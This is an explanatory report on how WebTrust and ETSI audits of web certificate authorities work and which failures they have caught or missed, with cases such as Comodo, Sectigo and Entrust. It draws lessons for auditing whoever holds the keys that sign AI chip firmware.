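# What WebTrust and ETSI audits of certificate authorities have caught and missed, and what that means for signing AI chip firmware

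## How browsers decide which certificate authorities to trust

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation whose digital signature vouches for who controls a website name, a public key or a piece of software. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs that they trust. The companies that keep those lists require each CA to pass an independent audit every year, under either WebTrust, a scheme of the accounting profession, or the standards of ETSI, a European standards body. Intruders have nevertheless broken into audited CAs, and other audited CAs have issued certificates they should not have issued or hidden what they did. Much of that record is public, so it can help anyone considering periodic audits elsewhere, including for AI chips. If a chip checks a digital signature before it runs new firmware (its lowest-level software), whoever holds the signing key decides what the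 chip will run. Customers and governments may want some assurance about the key holder, much as browser makers want it about CAs.

### From a bank's website to a root certificate

When someone types the address of her bank, bank.example, into a browser, the request passes through a Wi-Fi router, an internet provider and several other networks, and anyone who controls one of them could answer in the bank's place. Encryption alone would not protect her, because the encrypted connection might be to a thief. The browser first has to learn which public key belongs to the bank. The bank publishes this key and keeps a matching private key on its server, and only the private key can produce signatures that match the public key. The browser learns the bank's public key from a certificate, a small file signed by a certificate authority (CA) that pairs the name bank.example with the key.

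The browser then works its way up a chain.

1. The bank's server sends its own certificate, together with the certificate of an intermediate CA, which is a signing key that the CA uses for day-to-day issuance.
2. The browser checks that the name on the bank's certificate matches the address and that the certificate has not expired. It uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the bank's certificate.
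3. The CA's root key made the signature on the intermediate's certificate, so the browser checks that signature with the root's public key.
4. Above the root there is nobody. CCADB (2026), the policy of a database that several browser makers share, defines a root certificate as one that the root CA signs for itself, and such a signature proves nothing to a stranger. The browser accepts the root only because the browser's maker has put it on a built-in list, the root store.
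5. The bank's server proves that it holds the private key that matches its certificate, and the two sides set up encryption.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) explains that the user may see a warning or an error page if the chain leads to no root on the list. Intermediate certificates limit the damage if a key leaks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, forbids CAs to issue certificates to customers directly from a root. A CA can therefore lock its root key away and, if an intermediate key leaks, revoke that intermediate without losing the root.

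### Why one weak authority endangers every site

The browser never checked whether the bank had chosen that CA. It accepts a valid chain to any root in its store. If a CA the bank has never heard of signs a certificate for bank.example, and a criminal obtains that certificate and its private key, he can impersonate the bank to anyone whose traffic he can intercept. The bank cannot prevent this by choosing its own CA carefully.

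A CA's reach can be limited, but such limits are exceptions. One technical limit is a name constraint, a field in an intermediate's certificate that lists the domains for which it may sign. Mozilla encourages CAs to constrain their intermediates but does not require it, and says that doing so "may not be practical in some cases". Browser makers can also set limits by policy. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp at Indiana University, records that Microsoft confined government CAs to .gov domains and their own country. A domain owner, such as a bank, can also publish a list of the CAs that may issue for its domain. CAs check this list before issuing, but browsers ignore it, so it offers little protection against a CA that is dishonest or under an intruder's control.

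Serrano and colleagues counted 347 active roots in Microsoft's program in November 2018 and 178 in Apple's systems at about the same time. The number of CAs was smaller, because one CA often owns several roots. They also cite Braun and colleagues, who found that users automatically trust a huge number of CAs but use very few. From 15 September 2027, Chrome will generally include at most two roots per owner. Google presents this as a way to reduce the attack surface.

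Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* defines mis-issuance as issuing any certificate in breach of an applicable standard or process. Mozilla includes certificates issued to someone who should not have received them, certificates with information that the CA did not properly check, and certificates with the wrong technical constraints or a forbidden algorithm. A certificate with a malformed field and a certificate for bank.example issued to a thief each count as one mis-issuance, so totals of mis-issued certificates are hard to interpret without knowing what was wrong with them.

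### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Before a CA signs a certificate, it has to check that the applicant controls the domain and, for some types of certificate, that the applicant is the company it claims to be. The CA may leave some of this checking to a partner, called a registration authority. It may also let another organisation run an intermediate CA beneath its root. Google holds the root's owner responsible for the compliance of all these organisations, so Chrome can stop trusting a CA because of another organisation's conduct.

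A root program is the team at a browser or operating-system maker that decides which CAs its products trust. The important ones are at Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft. Other companies also build Mozilla's list into their products. For years, Chrome relied mostly on the operating system's list. According to Chromium, Chrome began moving to its own list with version 105 on every major platform except iOS, where Apple's policies prevent it.

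Getting onto a list takes a while, and around 30 CAs were in Mozilla's queue in March 2026, according to meeting notes from the CA/Browser Forum (2026). Mozilla charges no fee and decides through a public process, based on the risk to typical users of its products. The applicant must submit its policy documents, an auditor's report on the ceremony in which it generated its root key, and audit reports covering all the time since then. It must also show that customers can get certificates from it automatically. Google considers whether a root brings Chrome's users more value than risk. A CA therefore needs a good audit to get onto a list and stay there, but a good audit doesn't guarantee either. Mozilla may reject an applicant without explaining why.

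A root program can sanction a CA by distrusting it, which means it stops accepting some or all of the CA's certificates. Mozilla reserves the right to remove a root at any time and for any reason. A gentler option is to set a cut-off date. Chrome continues to accept certificates that the CA issued up to that date until they expire, and rejects later ones by default, which gives websites time to move to another CA. The difference may not matter much to the CA. *Certificate Authority Audits and Browser Root Program Requirements*, a 2013 industry group article that is now the PKI Consortium's, calls removal "effectively a death sentence" for the business and gives the Dutch CA DigiNotar as an example.

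Most of the rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers have met since 2005. Its Baseline Requirements are the minimum rules for issuing website certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* describe the group as a voluntary gathering with no regulatory power. Changing the rules requires two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and a majority of those cast by software makers. The bodies behind the audit schemes may attend as associate members but cannot vote. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* describes its contents as "necessary (but not sufficient)" and binds a CA only once software makers adopt and enforce it.

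Certificate authorities (CAs) can vote to block changes to the common rules, the Baseline Requirements, but each browser maker can still write stricter terms into its own root program's policy. Mozilla states that its policy prevails wherever it conflicts with the Baseline Requirements. However, Google points out that no single organisation, including Google, can excuse a CA from those requirements.

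### Who pays the auditor and who relies on the report

The CA hires and pays its own auditor. Mozilla requires the CA to obtain an audit, and if it finds the audit inadequate, it can make the CA buy another for the same period, from a different firm if necessary. But the report mainly serves other people. Root programs use it to decide whether to keep the CA on their lists of trusted CAs, and everyone who opens a website depends on that decision, usually without knowing the audit exists.

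The audit system leaves room for two conflicts of interest. In the first, described by Serrano and colleagues, a CA earns money by selling as many certificates as it can, while the harm from a bad certificate falls largely on people who never bought one. The second is that the CA chooses its own auditor and has the most to lose from a bad report. This second conflict alone does not show that auditors go easy on CAs. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and an audit is worthless to a CA if browsers have lost confidence in the auditor. Root programs also have some control over the choice of auditor. WebTrust auditors must be enrolled with CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, and ETSI auditors must belong to a European council of accredited assessors, but Mozilla may refuse an auditor who meets the formal qualifications or accept one who does not.

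The public audit report gives the auditor's conclusion and the scope of the audit. Mozilla acknowledged in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that the usual reports show little about a CA's controls or how the auditor tested them. For audit periods starting in or after July 2027, Mozilla will require a second, more detailed report, which it can ask to see but the public cannot.

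### The public records

Anyone who wants to know how well the audits have worked has to start from four sets of records.

The audit statements are public, and a CA must normally provide one within 92 days of the end of the audited period. CCADB rules require the statement to identify the auditor, the period, the standards, the CA certificates in scope, and the locations that the auditor did and did not examine. The statement must also list the auditor's findings and every incident that occurred or remained open during the period.

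CAs publish incident reports on their failures in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. Under CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026), a CA has 72 hours from learning of a failure to make a first disclosure, and 14 days from then to publish a full report. Outsiders may open a report too. The CA must mark the source of the disclosure as "Self Reported", "Third Party Reported" or "Audit". This field is the most direct evidence available of who finds which failures.

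CAs must file incident reports however small the failure, and CCADB warns that the existence of a report does not generally indicate a serious problem. For example, *CFCA*, a January 2026 report by songxinlei, is about the Chinese authority CFCA filing a full incident report on an earlier matter 14 days late. The labels on reports can also mislead. In Mozilla's *CA/Bug Triage*, "audit-finding" marks something that came out of an audit, while "audit-failure" means that the CA did not have an audit done or did not upload it, not that an auditor overlooked something.

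CAs in Mozilla's program have to follow its mailing list, *dev security policy*, where people debate what these records show. The shared Common CA Database (CCADB) links each CA certificate to its audit statements and policy documents. Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs in which anyone can search for website certificates, provides a check that depends on neither the CA nor its auditor.

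### What counts as caught and what counts as missed

An audit *catches* a failure if the auditor finds or reports it before anyone else, including the CA's own staff. An audit *misses* a failure that existed within the audited period and scope but went unreported. A failure is *out of scope* if it lay in a place, system, partner or period that the audit did not cover. It is *not asked* if the auditor examined the right place but none of the criteria dealt with the problem.

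Suppose a CA's audit covers a calendar year, and in March a software fault lets the CA issue some certificates without checking that the applicants control the domains. If the auditor tests a sample of orders, notices the gap and reports it, the audit has caught the failure. If the auditor issues a clean report and a researcher finds the bad certificates a few months later, the audit has missed it. If the faulty software ran only at a second site, which the audit statement lists as not audited, the failure was out of scope.

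Mozilla notes that an approved checking method occasionally has a hole that lets attackers through, even when the CA's software works perfectly and the CA applies the method to every order. An auditor who compared the CA's practice with the approved method would find nothing wrong, so the failure belongs under "not asked." A better auditor would not help, because the rule itself has to change.

Audit rules partly determine which certificates an audit covers and what its report discusses. Mozilla does not require audit reports for name-constrained intermediate certificates, and Google expects only a self-audit for intermediates that cannot issue website certificates. CCADB rules direct auditors to report only on whether a CA meets the audit criteria, and discourage any further advice. An auditor who notices a danger outside the criteria may well tell the CA's management, but the public report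 is not meant to include it.

A failure that an auditor finds during the work counts as caught even if the CA reports it first. The CA has 72 hours to disclose such a finding, so its incident report can appear months before the audit statement. The statement must list every incident from the period, including failures that the CA or an outsider had already made public, but those don't count as caught by the audit. If an outsider exposes a failure before the auditor has had a chance to look, the audit neither caught nor missed it. A failure that the auditor raised only in private counts as missed, because the people who rely on the report did not learn of it from the audit.

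## What WebTrust and ETSI audits examine

Auditors mostly find what the standards require them to look for, so the standards are a first guide to which failures an annual audit could catch. WebTrust, the accountants' scheme, and the ETSI standards, which mainly European CAs choose, both date from 2000. A WebTrust auditor gives an opinion on the CA managers' claims about the past year, while an ETSI assessor certifies that the CA's system meets a list of requirements.

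### Where the two schemes came from

Before 2000, a CA that wanted an outside opinion could ask accountants for a SAS 70 report, a format designed to inform a company's auditors about controls at a contractor, such as a payroll processor. The PKI Consortium describes it as too weak for CAs because each CA could define its own control objectives. Browser makers did not require even that. *What's Wrong with the Bylaws* (Sleevi, 2018), a slide deck written for the CA/Browser Forum while Ryan Sleevi was at Google, sums up Netscape's early approach as "Convince us and pay us", at a price of $150,000. Microsoft began to require audits in 2001, and Mozilla began to review them in public in 2004.

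AICPA/CICA's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2000) is a draft that the American and Canadian accountants' institutes published for comment in February of that year. Version 1.0 followed in the summer. It drew on X9.79, a draft American banking standard for running a CA, and on legal guidelines from the American Bar Association. Version 2.0 came out in 2011, and version 2.1, in 2017, added criteria for moving CA keys between places and systems. CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) is version 2.2.

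ETSI published its first standard for CAs, TS 101 456, in December 2000. It also descends from the banking standard, but it covered the "qualified" certificates behind certain electronic signatures, to which a 1999 EU directive had given legal force. A second standard, TS 102 042, extended the requirements to other certificates, including those for websites. According to Sleevi, TS 101 456 set out what a CA should do but not how an assessor should check it, and for some years practice varied from country to country. A 2008 EU regulation led to national bodies that accredit assessors, and ETSI then wrote a standard for assessors, now EN 319 403-1.

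The Baseline Requirements fix the versions that browsers accept today. In the text that the CA/Browser Forum (2026) has under review, a CA may choose between two main routes:

- **WebTrust:** the general criteria in version 2.2 or newer, together with separate WebTrust criteria for website certificates and for network security.
- **ETSI:** EN 319 411-1, version 1.4.1 or newer, which covers CAs. It builds on EN 319 401, the general requirements for every "trust service provider", ETSI's name for CAs and similar organisations.

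According to CCADB, a CA that issues website certificates needs at least three audits under either scheme: a general one, one for network security and one for the Baseline Requirements. If it also issues Extended Validation certificates, for which it checks the customer's identity more strictly, it needs a fourth.

Both schemes lag behind the rules they test, so an auditor may be checking a CA against an older version of the requirements than the one it must follow. CPA Canada revises the WebTrust criteria less often than the CA/Browser Forum revises its requirements, and new criteria apply only to audit periods that begin after a set date. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), ETSI assessors cannot simply move to the newest standards because the EU's implementing acts name specific versions.

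### One WebTrust audit from start to finish

Hong Kong's Postmaster General runs a certificate authority, Hongkong Post, with the company Certizen as its agent. In its *Independent Assurance Report*, RSM Hong Kong (2026) gave an opinion on the authority for calendar year 2025, using version 2.2.2 of the general criteria.

1. The managers set out what the audit would cover. They listed two root CAs, five CAs beneath them, and the versions of each certification practice statement in force. A certification practice statement is a CA's public account of how it checks applicants, guards its keys and revokes certificates.
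2. The managers made a written claim, called the assertion. They claimed that throughout 2025 they had disclosed their practices and had maintained effective controls over keys, applicants' details, access to systems and several other matters.
3. The auditor compared the CA's controls with the criteria. A criterion is a broad goal, for example that the CA should have controls to ensure that it identifies and manages security risks. CPA Canada suggests controls for most criteria, such as a security policy that management has approved, but the list is illustrative and each CA may adapt it.
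4. The auditor tested. RSM studied the CA's practices, tested a selection of transactions, checked whether controls had worked and carried out whatever other procedures it thought necessary. It did not disclose how many transactions it tested.
5. The auditor gave an opinion. RSM concluded that the managers' assertion was "fairly stated, in all material respects".
6. The CA could then apply to display the WebTrust seal, a badge that links to the report.

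RSM gave "reasonable assurance", the accountants' term for a high level of confidence that stops short of certainty and has no set percentage. The managers claimed only that their controls gave reasonable assurance that, for example, outsiders could not get into the CA's systems. RSM then gave reasonable assurance that this claim contained no material error, meaning one large enough to matter to a reader. A CA can therefore issue some bad certificates in a year and still deserve a clean opinion. RSM added that people make mistakes and get round controls, and that controls which worked in 2025 might stop working later.

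Hongkong Post uses outside registration authorities for some of its checks on applicants, and RSM did not examine their controls. If one of those authorities had approved an impostor, the failure would have been outside the audit's scope.

An auditor can modify the opinion in three ways. A qualified opinion means the assertion is fair except for the faults the auditor names. An adverse opinion means the faults are so serious and widespread that the assertion as a whole is not fair. A disclaimer means the auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion. CCADB does not generally treat a qualification as a reason to remove a CA, on the grounds that audits are supposed to bring problems out. This is sensible, because a CA that expected removal after any adverse finding would have an incentive to look for a less thorough auditor.

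### A date or a period

Some audits cover a point in time and others a period. Suppose a new CA has built its system but has not issued any certificates. An auditor can examine the design on 1 June and conclude that the controls are suitable and in place, but there are no transactions to test. Accountants call the resulting report Type 1. A year later, the auditor can test whether the controls worked throughout the period from 1 June to 31 May and issue a Type 2 report.

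Browser makers want working CAs to have period-of-time audits. The CA/Browser Forum requires an unbroken series of audit periods, none longer than a year. Under Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements*, a CA may use a point-in-time audit to show that it has fixed the problems in a qualified report, but not to replace the next period-of-time audit. Without these rules, a CA could fix its problems just before a point-in-time audit and leave its earlier failures unexamined.

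A period audit still covers only past events. If an intruder gets in during the first week of a one-year period, a reader who relies on the audit report alone may wait nearly 15 months to learn of it, because the CA has about three months after the period ends to publish the report.

### One ETSI certification from start to finish

Each EU country has a national accreditation body, which checks that an assessment firm is competent and independent before the firm can carry out ETSI audits of CAs. An accredited firm is called a "conformity assessment body". The check uses ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, and EN 319 403-1, which adds ETSI's requirements for firms that audit CAs.

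The CA hires one of these firms, and they agree on which services and certificate types to assess. EN 319 411-1 has different sets of requirements for different types, such as a certificate that confirms only control of a domain and one that also names a company. For each requirement, the assessors examine how the CA has designed its system and procedures, and check records to see whether the CA operates as designed.

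The firm then decides whether to issue a certificate of conformity, which is separate from the certificates that the CA sells to websites. Sleevi describes three possible results: certified, not certified, or passed with faults still to fix. A CA that passes with faults gets its certificate by agreeing in its contract to meet the outstanding requirements within 90 days. The firm also writes an audit attestation letter for the browser makers and normally publishes it on its own website.

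After certification, the CA must tell its assessors about changes to its system. If a change would put the CA in breach, the assessors can demand corrections, carry out an extra audit, or suspend or withdraw the certificate. They may also carry out surveillance audits, which are checks between full assessments. The CA/Browser Forum requires the audit statement to indicate which kind of audit took place.

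A CA that offers "qualified" services under eIDAS, the EU regulation that replaced the 1999 directive, sends its assessment report to a national supervisory body. That body grants or withdraws qualified status, and each country publishes a list of approved providers. Browser makers still decide whether to trust the CA for ordinary website certificates, and a government listing does not oblige them to.

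### How the schemes differ

Most of this comparison follows Sleevi, whose account dates from 2018.

| | WebTrust | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor produces | An opinion on the managers' claims | A certificate that the system meets the requirements |
| Time covered | A past period | The present and future, with some evidence from the past |
| What the audit starts from | A root certificate and the CAs beneath it | The organisation and whatever CA certificates it operates |
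| What happens to defects | The auditor qualifies the opinion or modifies it in another way | The CA corrects them under contract, or loses the certificate |
| Who admits auditors | CPA Canada licenses firms to use the WebTrust name; accountancy bodies set professional standards | National accreditation bodies |

A WebTrust opinion does not cover a root that the managers leave off their list, so the auditor might overlook it. An ETSI assessor starts with the whole company and so has more reason to ask what else it runs. Browser makers have narrowed this gap by requiring both kinds of audit statement to list every root and intermediate certificate that the audit covered.

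WebTrust and ETSI audits differ more in how they report defects. The word "qualified" in a WebTrust report shows that the auditor found a problem. The ETSI scheme has no equivalent term, and according to Sleevi, its assessors might or might not identify faults that the CA was still correcting. Root programs have since closed much of this loophole. CCADB requires a list of findings and forbids auditors to present a breach as a "recommendation" or an "opportunity for improvement".

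The ETSI model has one advantage in theory. A WebTrust opinion covers a past period, so later events don't change it, although CPA Canada can suspend the seal. An ETSI certificate is a continuing claim, so the firm that issued it has to respond when the CA changes something or breaks a rule. This helps only if the firm learns of the problem, and the scheme makes the CA responsible for reporting it.

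Under either scheme, the CA/Browser Forum requires auditors to be independent of the CA and proficient in both the technology and auditing. They must also carry at least $1 million of professional liability insurance, unless they are government audit agencies. Disputes later arose over whether particular auditors were competent and independent, most notably in the case of the Chinese authority WoSign.

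### How likely is a sample to find a bad certificate?

A large CA issues too many certificates for people to read them all. Under Mozilla's *CA/BR Audit Guidance*, the auditor must cover every root and intermediate certificate but may sample the certificates the CA sells to customers.

Suppose a CA issued 100,000 certificates in a year and 100 of them, or 0.1%, were bad. If an auditor picks 25 at random, the chance that all 25 are good is 0.999^25, or about 97.5%, so the auditor has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any bad certificates. If the auditor picks 3,000 instead, or 3%, the chance of finding at least one bad certificate rises to about 95%.

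The next table gives the chance of finding at least one bad certificate among 100,000, for both sample sizes.

| Bad certificates | Sample of 25 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 26% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 22% | Almost certain |
| 10,000 | 93% | Almost certain |

A sample of 25 is good for finding frequent faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones. If staff skip a required approval one time in ten, the auditor will very probably notice. But even the 3% sample will usually miss an attack, because an attacker needs only one certificate to impersonate a bank.

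The 3% figure in the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements applies to the CA's own staff, not to the outside auditor. Every quarter, they must check a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates issued since the previous sample, or one certificate if that is more. Since March 2025, the CA should also run automated checks for technical errors on the sample. The 95% chance in the example therefore applies to the CA's own check, which is useful if the CA is honest and careful, but a CA that wanted to hide something could ignore what its sample turned up.

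The Baseline Requirements set no sample size for the outside auditor, so the figure of 25 is only an illustration. General audit practice leaves the number to the auditor's judgement. AICPA's *Audit Sampling Audit Guide* lists the factors as risk, the amount of error the auditor can tolerate, the amount expected and how much the items vary. An auditor who thinks a CA is well run can justify a small sample. The guide also covers nonstatistical sampling, so the auditor need not choose at random. Sampling may work much better than the table suggests if a skilled auditor picks the oddest-looking orders, or worse if the auditor takes the orders the CA hands over.

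Browser makers have tried to find out what auditors do. A draft of the CCADB policy would have required auditors to disclose their sampling methods for audit periods starting after 15 January 2027. When the CA/Browser Forum discussed it in March 2026, Tim Crawford of the accounting firm BDO objected that CAs' records come in many forms, that audits of company accounts under American law do not include statistical samples, and that an auditor might not be able to confirm the full population of items. Chris Clements of Google Chrome suggested dropping the requirement until the parties could define it better, and the others agreed. An Amazon representative then asked for a presentation on how auditors choose their populations. The policy that took effect later that month does not require audit statements to cover sampling.

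Public audit reports still omit the sample size 26 years after the first WebTrust criteria, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation above for a real CA. Mozilla will also require a detailed controls report, which must describe the auditor's tests and their results and so may give browser makers the sample size.

### What a sample of records cannot show

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad certificate in his sample. If he spots only half of them, the 95% falls to about 78%. Some defects would escape him even if he read every record.

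Auditors draw their sample from a list of certificates that the CA normally supplies. If an intruder or a dishonest employee issues a certificate and deletes the log entry, the certificate won't be on the list, and a sample of any size will miss it. Crawford's worry about confirming the population is a version of this problem. The remedy is a second list that the CA doesn't control, such as the public Certificate Transparency logs.

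A certificate's file may contain a record that someone checked the applicant's control of a domain when nobody did, or it may contain false dates. An auditor who compares the certificate with its file will find that they agree.

A thief who copies a CA's signing key can make certificates on his own computer, and the CA's records will look normal. An auditor judging this risk has to examine how the CA stores its keys, who can reach them and whether anyone has monitored the network. WebTrust and ETSI audits both include such checks, but an auditor who looks at access controls on one date learns little about what happened in the server room months earlier or later.

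A faulty random number generator can produce a key that an attacker can guess. The minutes of the key ceremony, the scripted and witnessed procedure in which a CA creates its keys, may still be complete and correctly signed, so only a mathematical test of the key itself will reveal the fault.

A CA's records don't show whether an approved checking method is flawed, or whether a partner's controls work if the auditor did not examine them.

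A fault that affects every certificate, such as a malformed field, will appear in even a sample of one. The auditor will notice it only by knowing the rule it breaks or running software that checks for it.

### Whom the audits are for

Sleevi argued in 2018 that people expected the wrong thing from these reports. In his account, lawyers and accountants developed CA audits largely to settle who would bear the loss when something went wrong. A CA would publish its practices, and an accountant would confirm that it had described them fairly. Users would then read the CA's documents, decide whether to trust each certificate, and bear the loss if they chose badly. He concluded that anyone who relies on an audit to learn whether a CA is trustworthy is "misusing the system".

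According to CPA Canada's *Overview of WebTrust services*, the programme exists to increase consumers' confidence in online commerce and in the technology behind certificates. CPA Canada goes further in the WebTrust criteria, writing that people who rely on a certificate need some way to gauge how far to trust it, and that it developed the principles with those people in mind.

The wording of actual opinions is closer to Sleevi's description. RSM Hong Kong wrote its report solely for the CA's managers, so that they could obtain and display the seal, and accepted no liability to anyone else. It also gave no opinion on whether the CA's services suited any customer's purpose. Under these clauses, the auditor accepts no duty to a browser user who loses money to an impostor, though they don't mean that RSM did the work badly.

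Sleevi's argument describes current practice less well. Hardly any users read a certification practice statement, and browser makers decide for them which CAs to trust. Browser makers have also added requirements that serve security rather than allocate losses, and Sleevi says that audits need not keep their original purpose. He points out that Mozilla reviewed CAs in public from the start because it expected audits alone to be inadequate.

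## What auditors have put in their reports

WebTrust auditors do report faults publicly. By August 2018, several had qualified their opinions because a CA had not responded to incident reports within 24 hours, according to Wayne Thayer, then at Mozilla. His mailing-list thread *Misissuance and BR Audit Statements* (2018) compared that year's audit statements on the Baseline Requirements (BR) with the incidents already in Bugzilla. In it, he also praised the Danish office of the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) for its qualified report on the CA Telia.

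An annual audit is well suited to catching slow replies to complaints. Complaints and replies are both dated, and a CA that misses the deadline once probably misses it often, so even a small sample should contain a few late replies. But anyone whose complaint was ignored already knew about it, so these qualifications show that auditors confirmed and recorded a fault, not that they were the first to notice it.

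### How a fault appears in a WebTrust report

The part of a WebTrust report that matters most is a short list of claims by the CA's managers. AffirmTrust (2024) published a report on its Extended Validation certificates, and the claims in it run roughly as follows:

1. AffirmTrust disclosed its practices and provided its services in line with them.
2. It had effective controls to give reasonable assurance that its keys and certificates were protected throughout their lives.
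3. Its controls also gave reasonable assurance that it properly checked customers' details, "for the registration activities performed by AffirmTrust". The words in quotation marks leave out any checks that a partner carried out.
4. All this was in accordance with version 1.8 of the WebTrust criteria for such certificates.

When an auditor qualifies an opinion because a CA took a week to answer several complaints, the auditor adds a paragraph that describes the late answers and names the criterion they breach. The qualification does not affect the CA's other claims. A browser maker can see which control failed and ask the CA what it has done about the failure.

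Auditors can also point something out without treating it as a fault. In a recent report on Entrust's code-signing service, the auditor included a section headed "Emphasis of matters", which begins "Without modifying our opinion". It says that Entrust discontinued its other public-facing services as of 8 September 2025 and was transferring some keys to another CA, Sectigo. Entrust generated no new keys in the period, so the auditor left the controls on key generation out of scope, which someone who read only the opinion would not know.

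### Known incidents and the 2018 audit statements

Thayer expected many of the 2018 reports to include qualifications because CAs had documented so many incidents over the previous year, and some did. He called Deloitte's report on Entrust, which included two of the three issues recorded in Bugzilla, one of many positive examples. Other reports disappointed him, and Ryan Sleevi gave a report on DigiCert as another disappointing example.

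| CA | Auditor | Known problems in the period | In the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Deloitte | Three issues | Two of the three |
| GlobalSign | EY | Stray metadata in the fields that identify a certificate's holder | Nothing |
| Comodo | EY, New York | Six Bugzilla entries, including a faulty way of checking control of domains | Nothing |
| DigiCert | Scott S. Perry CPA | Badly configured certificates for .onion addresses (sites on the Tor network), and two other issues | Nothing that Sleevi could find |

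Thayer thought some of these omissions were worse than others. He could see why EY might regard GlobalSign's metadata as too minor a breach to merit a qualification, though he would have liked EY to note it. Comodo's list was much longer, with six entries. Four concerned CAA, the record in which a domain owner names the CAs that may issue certificates for its domain. Another covered assorted mis-issuances and a failure to respond to an incident report within 24 hours. Other auditors had qualified their opinions over the same failure to respond.

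Comodo's Rob Stradling had posted the audit reports in a Bugzilla entry, *Sectigo audit reports* (2018). Sectigo is the name Comodo's CA business later took. Thayer asked there whether Comodo had told EY about the incidents. About three months later, Comodo answered that it had not, and that it had failed to offer the evidence when EY was gathering material. It said it had not meant to mislead anyone and had changed its internal process so that the auditors would get such evidence in future.

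This doesn't entirely excuse EY. Thayer thought it reasonable to question an auditor's competence when so many known issues were missing, though he did not expect auditors to copy lists out of Bugzilla. A sample will often miss rare errors, but Bugzilla is public and free to search, and an auditor who had looked there would have known which of Comodo's controls to test hardest. Thayer proposed that Mozilla require CAs to disclose incidents to their auditors, which would address Comodo's part of the problem.

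Thayer also opened a Bugzilla entry on Ernst & Young New York to record that it had given Comodo clean audits despite several known issues, and he marked a concern against Scott S. Perry's firm in CCADB. Ben Wilson, who was at DigiCert, promised that its managers would disclose more, and then asked, "What about all of the other audit firms?" The question was fair because Thayer had picked out reports that caught his eye, so we can't tell from his examples how often auditors left out known incidents.

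Thayer's method was also limited because he could compare the reports only with incidents that were already public. If Deloitte had discovered and reported a fourth problem at Entrust that nobody else knew about, that would have been a catch in the strict sense, but his count of two out of three would not reflect it.

### Why ETSI auditors kept their findings private

Thayer called the ETSI audits "an even bigger problem" because the scheme has no qualified reports, and cited the audits of Actalis and SwissSign as recent examples.

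Clemens Wanko of TÜV Austria replied on behalf of ETSI's committee and the council of accredited assessors. He said that assessors do look at how a CA handles its incidents, including those in Bugzilla, and test whether any resulting changes work. They put the breaches they find, and the CA's countermeasures, in a detailed report to the CA. The public attestation is only a summary. If an assessor finds that a CA has mishandled an incident, they withhold the attestation until the CA has put it right. Wanko argued that publishing weak points was not advisable and that the details of security incidents should stay confidential.

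Disclosing a vulnerability before the CA has fixed it would indeed help attackers. But Thayer answered that the CA should fix a serious vulnerability at once, and that disclosing it afterwards would show people who trust the CA what risks they were taking and help other CAs avoid the same mistake. He also didn't see how an assessor could issue an unbroken series of attestations if a critical breach had occurred in one of the periods they covered. Apparently a breach no longer counted as critical once the CA had fixed it.

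Thayer had the stronger argument, because secrecy is justified only until the vulnerability is fixed. The CCADB rule that auditors must list their findings suggests that browser makers agreed with him.

ETSI attestations could still show what an audit covered. For example, TÜV NORD assessed Sectigo's European company for the period from 12 November 2023 to 20 October 2024. Its assessors were on site in Bradford and Manchester from 21 to 24 October. They did not visit the backup data centre in the United States, which, according to the attestation, Sectigo's WebTrust audits cover. Anyone worried about an intruder at the American site would need to read the WebTrust auditor's report.

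### Sectigo's 2020 reports: comments or findings?

EY audited Sectigo again for the year to 31 March 2020, this time from its Belgian office. The reports were late, and Nick France of Sectigo opened a Bugzilla entry about the delay, *Sectigo* (2020). The discussion soon moved to the reports' contents. EY had given an unmodified (clean) opinion and attached an appendix of incidents that it called "comments".

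One of the comments concerned certificates that Sectigo had not revoked in time. The certificates named a unit within an organisation, but Sectigo had checked only that the customers controlled their domains. Mozilla's guidance required delayed revocations to appear as a "finding" in the CA's next audit statement, so a participant named Matthias objected and asked whether a comment was a finding.

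In EY's report, a comment was something that Sectigo's managers had disclosed and that people had already posted in public forums. EY wrote that it had "considered the nature of these comments" in deciding what to test and how thoroughly. Matthias understood a finding to be the auditor's own conclusion that something was wrong. A list of comments shows that the auditor knew about the incidents, which was worth something after the Comodo episode, but it doesn't show what the auditor thought of them.

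Sleevi, who had helped to draft Mozilla's wording, replied that the list met the requirement. He said the purpose was to make sure that the CA told its auditor about each incident, and that browser makers could not make an auditor qualify an opinion. He thought the important point was that none of the incidents had led EY to qualify its opinion. Matthias accepted that he had been looking for a qualified opinion.

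### Were the incidents material?

EY never joined the discussion, so its reasoning has to be inferred from its report and the kind of opinion it gave. A WebTrust opinion concerns only material errors, so a CA that issued some bad certificates can still get a clean opinion. If 500 of the five million certificates a CA issues in a year break a rule, the error rate is one in 10,000, and an accountant could reasonably conclude that the controls worked. On this view, the auditor uses the incidents to decide where to look but bases the opinion on its own tests. Thayer had accepted a modest version of this argument in GlobalSign's case.

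The critics thought that Sectigo's incidents were evidence about its controls. Sleevi described an "unprecedented number of systemic failures" and said that some of this evidence should have affected the audit opinion. Another comment in the thread was that Sectigo had ignored issues for weeks. An error rate doesn't help much in judging faults like these. If a CA knowingly leaves a batch of bad certificates unrevoked past the deadline, or doesn't answer people who report problems, it doesn't matter how many good certificates it issued that year.

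Thayer pointed to a pattern in EY's reports. The 2018 reports were clean, despite the incidents that Comodo had not disclosed. The 2019 report on the Baseline Requirements was also clean but listed three breaches in an appendix. The 2020 reports took the same form, with a longer list. EY knew about the incidents in 2020, so it could no longer blame its client for not disclosing them.

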